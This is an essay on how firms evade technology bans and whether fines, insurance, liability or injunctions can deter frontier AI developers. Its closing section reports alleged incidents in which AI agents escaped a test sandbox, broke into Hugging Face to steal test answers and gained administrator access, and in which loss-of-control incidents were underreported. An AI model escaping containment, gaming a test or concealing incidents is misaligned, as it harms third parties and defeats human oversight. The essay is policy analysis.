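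Most of the surveillance continued after the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the automatic app alerts in April 2025 while her department checked whether they were legal. The alerts then went to Project NOLA's staff, who passed suspects' locations to the police by phone, text and email. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) found that the group was still sending the police what Lagarde called "unsolicited" tips that December. A council member had proposed rules for such cooperation, but the proposal did not advance.

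### Would firms do the same?

A facial recognition match is only a name and a place, which anyone can pass on by phone. Much of what companies want from AI, such as a credit score, a recommended rent or a shortlist of job applicants, is just as easy to pass on. A banned retailer could also end up in the same position as the New Orleans police unintentionally. If the owner of a shopping centre ran facial recognition at the entrances and warned every tenant about suspected thieves, the retailer would benefit without using the system itself.

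However, police forces help one another for free because they share a purpose, while a competitor has no reason to do the same for a banned retailer. The retailer would usually have to pay a vendor, which would create contracts and invoices that an investigator can demand. A firm that disobeys an FTC order also risks a civil penalty for each day it continues, whereas San Francisco did nothing to its police department.

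Suppose facial recognition is worth $4 million a year to a banned chain, and a discreet vendor charges $1 million a year more than the chain used to pay. The chain then gains $3 million a year by evading the ban. At the current maximum penalty, a year of disobedience could cost it about $19.4 million, so evasion pays only if the chain thinks its chance of getting caught is below about 15%.

That chance may well be lower than 15%. San Francisco's police had to list their searches in a yearly report, and journalists learned about Austin partly through public records requests. Private companies do not have to answer such requests. An authority that bans a firm from using a technology therefore has to get its own information through sworn reports, inspections and access to the firm's contracts.

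### New names and slightly different products

Project NOLA's cameras may also be a restricted product sold under another label. In 2018, Congress banned federal agencies from using equipment made by Dahua, a Chinese camera company, because of fears of spying. Since 2020, recipients of federal money have not been allowed to spend it on such equipment either. Several Project NOLA cameras look nearly identical to Dahua's, according to The Washington Post. Their product codes match a camera sold by a New York retailer that has acknowledged reselling Dahua equipment in the past, and Dahua makes the app that officers can use to view the footage.

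This doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. Lagarde would not say who makes the cameras, New Orleans does not pay for them, and nobody has shown that federal money paid for them. But Kirkpatrick said she didn't know who had made the cameras or the app, although some of her officers had installed the app on their phones. A rule against one manufacturer's products is hard to obey or enforce if buyers can't tell who made them.

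A ban on a function avoids this problem, but its reach depends on how it defines the function. The Marshall Project describes Track, a tool from the company Veritone that follows people by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. Track does not use biometric data, so it falls outside most laws that restrict how police identify people.

The FTC's order against Rite Aid partly guards against this. The five-year ban covers only systems that analyse faces, so it would not apply to a tool like Track. But the order's rules on testing and on notifying customers cover more security systems, including those that recognise people by their bodies, voices or movements. Rite Aid would probably have had to test a tool like Track before using it. The order against Rytr was easier to get around while it lasted, because it apparently did not cover a general writing assistant that produced a review when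 a user asked for one.

A company cannot evade a ban by changing its name, because it remains the same legal person. Everalbum renamed itself Paravision and still had to report to the FTC that it had deleted its models.

### Selling the business

A sale is different, because the buyer is a separate legal person. An American company that buys another company's assets, rather than its shares, usually doesn't take on the seller's liabilities. In a bankruptcy, a court can often approve a sale that frees the assets from other people's claims.

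Character.AI, a bankrupt service that lets people chat with AI companions, planned to auction its platform together with the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the plan, objecting that it had no safeguards for these users, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

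In early December, the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, which a court still has to approve. Its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that users' data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The objections may have led to that exception, although the company could have planned it anyway.

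Character.AI's sale helps to show which duties reach a buyer, although the firm wasn't escaping a ban. Laws that apply to every operator will apply to the new owner as soon as it runs the service. A promise by the old owner, or an order that names only the old owner, may not bind the new one unless the sale contract or the court extends it. The exclusion of minors' data is a term of this sale, so it protects minors only if the court approves it and somebody checks what data the buyer receives. Minors who registered as adults will presumably get no protection from it.

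A sale can also undo a ban's deterrent effect if the ban doesn't bind the buyer. Suppose a model is worth $30 million to a buyer who can use it freely, but only $10 million to one who has to obey the seller's ban. If the ban doesn't bind the buyer, the offender can sell the model for nearly $30 million and lose almost nothing. If it does, the price falls to about $10 million, and the offender loses about $20 million. In a bankruptcy, the creditors bear most of that loss, so they are likely to oppose making the buyer obey the ban.

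Not every duty should follow the asset, however. A conduct ban rests on the offender's own record, and there is no obvious reason to punish a competitor that buys one of Rite Aid's shops. The ban should instead follow the people who ran the business. Rite Aid's five-year ban names only the company, so an executive who left to run another chain could have installed facial recognition there immediately. Deletion orders and limits on the use of data should normally bind whoever acquires the data, because unlawfully collected photographs are just as unlawful on the buyer's computers.

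### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Even if a country blocks a supplier completely, its residents may still use the service. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to them. During the ban, people in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Guides to doing this soon appeared online.

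In the first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists at Monash University, measured the ban's effect using data on more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They compared the change in output in Italy after the ban with the change over the same days in Austria and France, which had no ban. Programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two business days after the ban, and then recovered.

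To study evasion, the researchers compared Italy with other EU countries using daily data on Google searches about VPNs and on the number of people using Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They found that use of these tools increased significantly after the ban. They thought programmers had probably lost time looking for ways around the block.

A larger version, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced this paper and reached different results on output. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used four working days before the ban and four after it. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active on GitHub in the first two business days after the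 ban, and the quality of their work improved. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing these users down.

The earlier 50% figure was always fragile, because programmers released software on only about 2.4% of days and the same paper's broader measures of output showed no significant change. The newer results are more reliable, and they contradict the popular idea that the ban badly hurt Italian programmers.

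If everyone had immediately used a VPN to evade the ban, it should have had no effect on anyone's work. The change among less experienced users suggests that many of them stopped using ChatGPT for a few days. The lack of a change among experienced developers is harder to interpret. They may have evaded the block quickly, used another tool such as GitHub Copilot, which stayed available, or not relied much on ChatGPT before the ban.

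The 2024 paper describes its evidence on VPNs and encrypted routing as "tentative". More searches for VPNs show that people were interested in getting around the block, but they don't measure how many succeeded or kept doing so. The ban probably reduced ChatGPT use in Italy without ending it. It also pressured OpenAI into responding within a month, which a privacy regulator might reasonably count as a success.

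A similar block would probably work less well against a nudifier. Many ChatGPT users could do without it for a few weeks or use something else, but someone who wants to make sexual images of a classmate has already looked for a specialised tool and may not mind setting up a VPN.

### Clauses that close the gaps

The Rite Aid order contains most of the clauses that lawyers use to prevent evasion. It forbids "deploying or using, or assisting in the deployment or use of" facial recognition, "whether directly or through an intermediary". "Intermediary" covers contractors, and "assisting" should also stop the company from letting somebody else mount cameras in its shops, as the businesses in New Orleans did. The ban applies to any business that Rite Aid controls or majority-owns, so the company could not have evaded it by moving the system to a subsidiary.

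The order is less clear about tips. If the owner of a shopping centre phoned Rite Aid about a match that the company had not asked for, Rite Aid could argue that it was not using the system. Austin's phrase "information obtained" would have settled this, and future bans should probably include similar wording. The clause would need an exception for emergencies, because a shop should be able to act on a warning that a violent person is on the way. Austin allows this in cases of "imminent threat or danger", with the city manager's approval.

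The order also reaches outside companies directly. Rite Aid had to send copies of the complaint and order to every third party that had received customers' images, or models based on them, and tell it to delete the images and models. Government bodies were an exception, so a police force could keep any images it had received. The duty to delete also binds anyone who knows about the order and is actively working with Rite Aid. A vendor that stopped working for the company in 2020 might not be bound, so it could perhaps ignore the request. But a vendor that has received a copy can't later claim it didn't know about the problem.

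Other clauses set deadlines for dealing with vendors and with changes of ownership:

| Event | What the order requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The order takes effect | Rite Aid tells third parties to delete images and models | 60 days |
| A third party replies | Rite Aid forwards the reply to the FTC | 10 days |
| A vendor handles customers' personal information | Rite Aid adds security terms to the contract | At renewal, or within 180 days |
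| A vendor suspects unauthorised access to the information | The vendor tells Rite Aid | 72 hours |
| The vendor relationship continues | Rite Aid reassesses the vendor's safeguards in writing | Every 24 months |
| A sale, merger or bankruptcy | Rite Aid notifies the FTC | 14 days |
| The FTC asks for records or sworn reports | Rite Aid supplies them | 14 days |

If Rite Aid had used a biometric surveillance system that the order allowed, it would have needed contracts requiring the vendors to obey the order and supply the information for its risk assessments. The FTC could also check on the company by posing as a customer or supplier. That power seems especially useful against evasion, since an investigator could offer Rite Aid a forbidden service and see whether it accepted.

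The order binds Rite Aid's "successors and assigns", and the bankruptcy court's approval extends to any trustee who takes over the company. Rite Aid also had to give a copy of the order to any business that resulted from a change in its structure and get a signed receipt. But Rite Aid only has to notify the FTC of a sale within 14 days of the change, so the agency might learn about it after the assets are gone. Requiring notice a month beforehand would give the FTC time to ask the court to impose conditions on the buyer.

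All these clauses restrict only one of the vendors' customers. The FTC's complaint did not name the vendors as defendants, and they remained free to supply other shops. Retail Dive reports that Reuters had identified them as DeepCam and FaceFirst. A ban on the supplier can protect shoppers at many stores, as Clearview's settlement in Illinois does by keeping its database from private companies. But an authority needs evidence that the supplier broke the law, and buyers may be able to switch to a competitor.

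Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020. It banned facial recognition not only for the police but also for private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. This leaves the police with fewer outside organisations to ask to use it for them. The Markup reports that Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying over the measure, and that a business group wanted exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks.

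### Rite Aid's earlier order on vendors

Rite Aid's history is a reason to doubt that vendor clauses are enough. A 2010 order required the company to choose service providers that could protect customers' personal information and to put suitable safeguards in their contracts. In 2023 the FTC accused it of violating that order since at least 2017, but the settlement did not establish whether it had. The charge concerned data security at service providers in general, not the accuracy of facial recognition.

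According to the complaint, Rite Aid had given personal information to more than 420 service providers since January 2017. Its written policy required new vendors to answer security questions and supply any existing security assessments, and required their contracts to cover data breaches. In practice, the FTC alleged, employees often assessed vendors by phone and left most of the form's eight standard questions unanswered, and numerous contracts had few or no security requirements. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid did not have a risk assessment done for one large pharmaceutical company that suffered a data breach in 2021.

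By January 2020, PricewaterhouseCoopers, an outside assessor required by the 2010 order, had told Rite Aid that the company was not consistently reassessing its vendors. By January 2022, a second assessor, Protiviti, had reported the same problem and several others. The FTC demanded the contracts and assessments in December 2022 and went to court a year later, almost four years after the first warning.

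So the audits worked better than the enforcement. The new order doesn't fully fix the enforcement problem, because Rite Aid had to send the FTC only the first assessment and could keep later ones until the agency asked for them. Sending every assessment would have taken almost no extra work. The company also paid no penalty for the alleged violations. Instead, the order gave it more detailed duties towards vendors, which is a weak response to a firm accused of neglecting the duties it already had.

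### Can a firm pass a fine to its vendor?

A fine needs less of this drafting than a ban does. If the law holds a retailer responsible for false accusations in its shops, the retailer owes the fine whether its own staff or a vendor ran the software. It can shift the cost only if the vendor has agreed by contract to reimburse it.

If the vendor repays the retailer half of the fine, the fine has to be twice as large to deter the retailer, just as if the state collected only half of it. The vendor's involvement reduces this problem, because the vendor now has a reason to prevent the violation or to charge more for taking the risk. If the vendor has no money, its promise to repay is worthless, and the retailer still owes the state the full amount.

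Rite Aid's vendors had shifted the risk onto Rite Aid. The first vendor disclaimed in its contract any responsibility for misidentifying people, and some of its alerts included a notice to the user that the entire risk "is with you". The bankruptcy court preserved any claims Rite Aid had against others for reimbursement, but these terms would probably have made it hard to recover much from that vendor.

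Firms can use vendors to avoid fines if the law punishes only whoever runs the system. Suppose a company with a turnover of €500 million hands its customer calls to a small call centre, which uses AI to infer its workers' emotions. If the company did this to its own staff, the AI Act's maximum fine would be €35 million. If only the call centre is liable and its turnover is €2 million, the maximum is €140,000. To fine the larger company, an authority would have to show that it was also responsible, for example because it had chosen the software or asked for the results.

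## Would fines deter frontier AI developers?

Fines should be easier to collect from frontier developers than from Clearview, whose European fines nobody could collect, or from the poorest vendors, which cannot pay. OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. It is unclear whether the legal maximums are large enough to matter to such companies, and whether any fine could match the harm that the most capable models might do.

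### Maximum fines and revenue

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is about $67 billion a year, or $184 million a day. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. By the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The table shows how long Anthropic takes to earn each maximum fine at its third-quarter rate.

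| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Example | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2 billion | 11 days |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 23 minutes |
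| Schatz-Warner bill (proposed) | $250,000 per violation per day | $91 million for one violation lasting a year | 12 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million for one violation lasting a year | 2 days |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $10 million for a first violation with a $100 million model | 78 minutes |

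Only the EU's maximum is large by these companies' standards. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) shows that the same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading information or refuses access to its model. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that it sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies on 1 September.

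The 3% ceiling applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours a company that is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Three per cent of those sums is $36 million and $489 million. The ceiling for a fine in 2026 would have been based on 2025 turnover, so it would have been far below the $2 billion in the table. A slow investigation may help the regulator, because the ceiling rises as long as the company keeps growing.

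The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The maximum fine of $1 million is therefore at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and about 0.0015% of Anthropic's. Smaller frontier developers have some duties too, but the Act's penalty section doesn't cover them.

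Legislators cut the bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). For a company just above the threshold, the maximum therefore fell from 10% of revenue to 0.2%.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that the two laws impose nearly the same duties, but the RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days. It also fines a large developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for operating without a current disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. Anthropic earns the yearly amount in about three minutes.

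Even small fines worked on the paper mills because they showed that the regulator had become tougher. A first fine under SB 53 would also show that the attorney general was paying attention, but the signal should be weaker because developers know that the next fine can't exceed $1 million per violation either. The fine might still embarrass a company that presents itself as careful, and embarrassment may be most of what legislators wanted from a transparency law.

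### Fines tied to computing costs

SB 1047, which California's governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would instead have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The lowest cap for a first violation would therefore have been about $10 million. For a model that cost $2 billion, the cap would have been $200 million for a first violation and $600 million for later ones.

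Computing costs have two advantages over turnover as a basis for fines. A young developer may spend billions on a model before it earns anything, so a fine of 3% of its turnover would not deter it. Computing costs also reflect how much a company has staked on one model, whereas turnover includes everything else it sells. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, would probably face a far higher EU maximum than Anthropic for the same breach.

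If fines are capped at a share of training costs, the cap can fall while capabilities rise. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model for a tenth of the price, the maximum fine also falls by nine-tenths. Training costs are also a poor guide to what the company gains. A model that cost $1 billion and earns $30 billion would bring a maximum first fine of $100 million, about 0.3% of those earnings. A law could instead set the maximum at a share of turnover or a share of training costs, whichever is higher, much as the AI Act already uses the higher of two figures.

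### Counting violations

A fine of $1 million per violation can be trivial or enormous, depending on how many violations a court finds. In 2019, Facebook settled with the FTC for $5 billion. At today's maximum of $53,088 per violation, the FTC would need about 94,000 violations to justify that sum. A company with billions of users can easily reach that number if each misled user counts as one violation. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is almost 19 times as high, but most of its duties concern documents, and a developer has few documents that could violate them.

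Suppose a large developer ignores SB 53 for a year. It publishes no framework, sends the state none of the four quarterly summaries of risks from its internal use of models, and releases six models without reports. The maximum fine for these 11 violations would be $11 million, which Anthropic earns in less than an hour and a half.

SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, and it has no clause that treats each day as a new one. If a developer skips a test it promised in its framework and then sells the model for 200 days, the maximum fine is $1 million if that counts as one violation and $200 million if each day counts separately. The attorney general could argue for the larger number, but a court might reasonably reply that legislators who wanted daily penalties would have written them into the law.

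A developer can also reduce the number of violations it risks by making its own framework vaguer. It breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its framework, so every specific promise is a possible violation. The law requires the framework to cover ten subjects, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but mostly leaves the content to the company. A lawyer would probably advise promising to "consider" outside testing instead of promising six weeks of it. The fine is so small that few companies would weaken their frameworks to avoid it, but more might if legislators raised it a hundredfold without setting minimum standards.

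The federal bills set fines for each day of a violation. Under the bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026, a violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million, and 22 such violations would match the EU's maximum for Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act's daily maximum is four times as high, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A third bill, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for developers who deploy an advanced model without taking part in a federal evaluation programme. According to Biometric Update, this is high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems too optimistic about the minimum, which is about 0.5% of Anthropic's current revenue, though a court could impose a larger fine.

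Daily fines grow until the developer complies, so they work well for a violation it can fix quickly, such as a missing report. They are less useful for a one-time act, such as releasing a model's weights to the public, because the developer can't undo the release and a single day's fine is tiny.

None of these bills is law. A House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead restrict state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft has its own penalties but could stop California and New York from enforcing theirs.

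### What a violation is worth

For a frontier developer, the main gain from breaking a rule is probably time. Suppose Anthropic could release a model one week early by skipping a safety test, and the early release would raise that week's revenue by 5%, or about $65 million. If half of that revenue is profit, the violation is worth about $32 million.

One fine under SB 53 or the RAISE Act would not deter this violation even if punishment were certain. The Schatz-Warner maximum would deter it if the violation lasted a year and the chance of punishment were above 35%. The EU's maximum of $2 billion would deter it even if the chance of punishment were only 1.6%. So the EU's maximum looks large enough to deter ordinary corner-cutting if companies expect the Commission to impose it.

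But a developer may be competing for far more than a week of sales. Investors briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. If neglecting safety raised the company's value by just 1%, the gain would be $20 billion, ten times the EU's maximum fine, so even the certainty of that fine would not deter the developer.

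Outsiders cannot easily tell which calculation is closer to how developers think. A one-week delay presumably rarely changes a company's value by 1%, but continuing to train while competitors pause might do so.

A company that is losing money can still face this temptation, and its losses don't make it especially afraid of fines. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". A fine of 3% of its current revenue would be $1.5 billion. Investors who already pay for its losses because they expect enormous profits later may be willing to pay for a fine too.

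### Harms larger than a company's assets

Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic could pay more than a hundred times that $1 billion. The judgment-proof problem, in which a firm cannot pay for all the harm it causes, therefore affects the richest developers only in disasters far above SB 53's threshold, though a start-up would be unable to pay at a much lower level of damage.

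If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of helping somebody cause a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. Even if the law set no limit on fines, a developer worth $2 trillion could lose only $2 trillion, so its owners' expected loss is $2 billion. Precautions that cost $5 billion and removed the risk would leave society $5 billion better off but the owners $3 billion worse off, so the owners have a financial reason not to take them.

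In practice, the fine might add almost no deterrence. Customers and investors would presumably desert a company that had helped to cause a pandemic, so its value would collapse even without a court case. In the worst cases, there might be no functioning court to impose a fine.

One way around this is to fine the company for taking the risk, as in Polinsky and Shavell's example of the substandard chemical tank. By that reasoning, the right fine for deploying this model without the precautions is $10 billion if authorities are certain to notice, and $20 billion if they notice half the time. Anthropic could afford either. It had $131 billion before its listing raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The legal limits therefore constrain these fines more than the company's wealth does. The EU's maximum is a fifth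 of the $10 billion fine, and SB 53's is a ten-thousandth of it.

But nobody can measure the one-in-1,000 risk, and reasonable experts could differ by a factor of 100. If the risk is one in 100,000, the right fine is only $100 million. An inspector can estimate how often old tanks rupture because many have ruptured, but no AI model has caused a disaster on this scale.

### Compulsory insurance

Mandatory insurance would make developers pay something for the risk of a disaster every year, not only after one happens. If each developer had to carry $20 billion of cover, an insurer that put the annual chance of a full claim at one in 1,000 would charge at least $20 million a year. The insurer would also want to examine the developer's safety work before issuing the policy.

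That premium is still tiny beside the expected harm of $10 billion. The policy covers only the first $20 billion of damage, so the insurer has no financial interest in whether the disaster costs $20 billion or $10 trillion. No insurer could cover the whole amount. A mandate would therefore help most with medium-sized disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals in several cities, and with developers poorer than Anthropic. Governments should settle the insured amount early if they design the mandate as carefully as Trout recommends.

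The insurance scheme for American nuclear power is a partial model for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The law also limits their total liability. A similar fund would give each AI developer a reason to object if a competitor became reckless, and the leading developers probably understand one another's risks better than any insurer does. But there are only a few leading developers, so a serious disaster could still exhaust the fund. They might also use their shared interest in safety as an excuse to keep competitors out.

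### Damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should use smaller cases to charge developers for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay the victim's losses plus punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster.

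Let r be the chance of the disaster, H the harm it would do, and s the chance of a smaller incident that has the same cause and leads to a successful lawsuit. The developer's expected payment equals the expected harm if the extra damages are

r × H ÷ s

In the pandemic example, r × H is $10 billion. If the chance of a revealing smaller incident is one in ten, the extra damages should be $100 billion, which Anthropic could pay. If the chance is one in 100, they should be $1 trillion, which would cost the owners half the company's value and which the victims would have trouble collecting. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that are likely to cause smaller incidents first, and it does nothing about a disaster that happens without one.

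Weil's approach has a clear advantage over ordinary fines because it makes the developer consider the worst outcome while there is still a company to punish. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, as Becker wanted. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed in its filing that a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. If the owner of such a system sued, an ordinary court would look mainly at the cost of the cleanup, while a court following Weil would ask how much harm the same failure could have caused with a more capable model or in a more sensitive system.

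American courts would probably resist awards of this size. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual losses. A $100 billion award to a victim who lost $10 million would be 10,000 times the loss. Judges and juries would also have to estimate r, which experts can't agree on. A legislature could avoid some of the constitutional trouble by putting the rule and a schedule of amounts in a statute, but someone would still have to choose the amounts.

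A more worrying objection is that developers might suppress the warning signs of a disaster without preventing it. A company could train its model to avoid small, visible failures, or settle quietly with the first victims. It would also have much more reason to hide incidents. SB 53's maximum fine for failing to report one is $1 million, too small to deter a company that could lose $100 billion by reporting it. The law also doesn't require reports of most near misses. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, legislators narrowed several types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

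Near-miss damages would therefore need a strict duty to report near misses, with penalties for concealment on the same scale as the damages. A discount for companies that come forward would also help. With those additions, the idea seems promising, at least for dangers such as hacking, where small incidents are frequent.

### Protection in return for certification

Another proposal would reward developers for accepting outside scrutiny. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified its model. Supporters expect specialised bodies to keep up with the technology better than legislators can. A developer that fears thousands of unpredictable lawsuits might accept demanding tests in exchange for certainty.

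The bargain works less well for the largest disasters, because protection is worth only what the developer would otherwise expect to pay. In the pandemic example, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's owners expect to lose only $2 billion, so protection is worth $2 billion to them. The company would refuse any certificate that required $5 billion of precautions unless protection from other lawsuits was worth at least $3 billion.

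Protection also removes the developer's reason to do more than the certificate requires, which is dangerous unless the tests are excellent. Certifiers that compete for developers' business could end up reporting what developers want, as the auditors in Gujarat did for factories until somebody else assigned and paid them. A state that tries this should assign the certifiers itself and withhold protection from any developer that conceals a problem from them. It could also protect certified developers only from punitive damages, so that victims could still recover their losses.

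### Discipline from customers and investors

Critics of larger fines can argue that frontier developers already have more to fear from the market than from any regulator. The available figures partly support this. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan. At the current rate, those customers are worth an average of about $3.4 billion a year each, so losing one of average size would reduce annual revenue by more than the EU's maximum fine. A 1% fall in the share price would remove $20 billion of market value. The company also warned that employees who joined because of its safety mission might leave if they thought it had abandoned that mission.

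Developers have also done some of what the laws require voluntarily. According to SB 53's findings, the major companies had already adopted safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, which is why legislators wanted a law. So reputation has had some effect, but more on whether companies published a framework than on how much they revealed in it.

Customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A bank will leave a developer whose model leaks its clients' data, but it has little reason to leave one whose model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Some customers want to do what the developer forbids, so a developer that enforces its policies loses revenue, at least in the short run. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Applied to revenue from the first half of the year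 alone, that share is roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion.

Investors, similarly, can lose only what they paid for their shares, so as shareholders they don't bear damage beyond the company's value. Large funds with holdings across the economy would lose money on their other investments in a pandemic, but they could do little at Anthropic except sell their shares, because the seven co-founders hold most of the power. The public warnings about catastrophe didn't stop the share price from jumping on the first day of trading. Investors may think the risk is very small, or they may have noticed that they would bear little of the losses.

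Caution can also reduce a developer's market value. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4% after news that its revenue had grown by only 45% in three months. At a value of $2 trillion, that fall would be $80 billion, or 40 times the EU's maximum fine. A developer that delayed a model for extra testing might suffer a similar fall, since investors would see the missing revenue immediately but might never learn about the accident that the delay prevented.

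Customers and investors can react only to incidents they hear about. If a developer would lose a customer worth $3.4 billion by reporting a serious incident, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million gives it almost no financial reason to report. Raising the fines for concealment would therefore strengthen market discipline. It would also be easier to justify than raising the fines for other violations, because a court can establish that a company hid an incident without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

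## Could frontier AI developers be restricted, audited or placed under court orders?

Most maximum fines are too low to worry the largest developers, so authorities may have to use orders instead. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, is seeking such orders in a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026.

### California's case against OpenAI

The case concerns a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a "sandbox", a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that two models got out through an unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction,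 took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that the agents attacked databases of widely used code and foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

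OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders can't check. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and says OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He says OpenAI misled its customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. Traditional examples are blocking a road or polluting a river. Bonta argues that careless testing endangers anyone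 whose computer is connected to the internet.

Both claims rest on general laws that are much older than frontier AI. Under SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably not count.

### Why the injunction matters more than the money

Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, each would owe $1.75 million. OpenAI earns that much in about 23 minutes at its third-quarter rate. If the court instead counted the 80 losses of control, each would owe $200,000.

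The deception claim could lead to a much larger penalty. If a judge counted each customer who read a misleading statement about safety as a separate violation, the maximum for a million customers would be $2.5 billion. But a judge can set a lower amount per violation, and Bonta would have to show that the statements were specific enough to mislead anyone.

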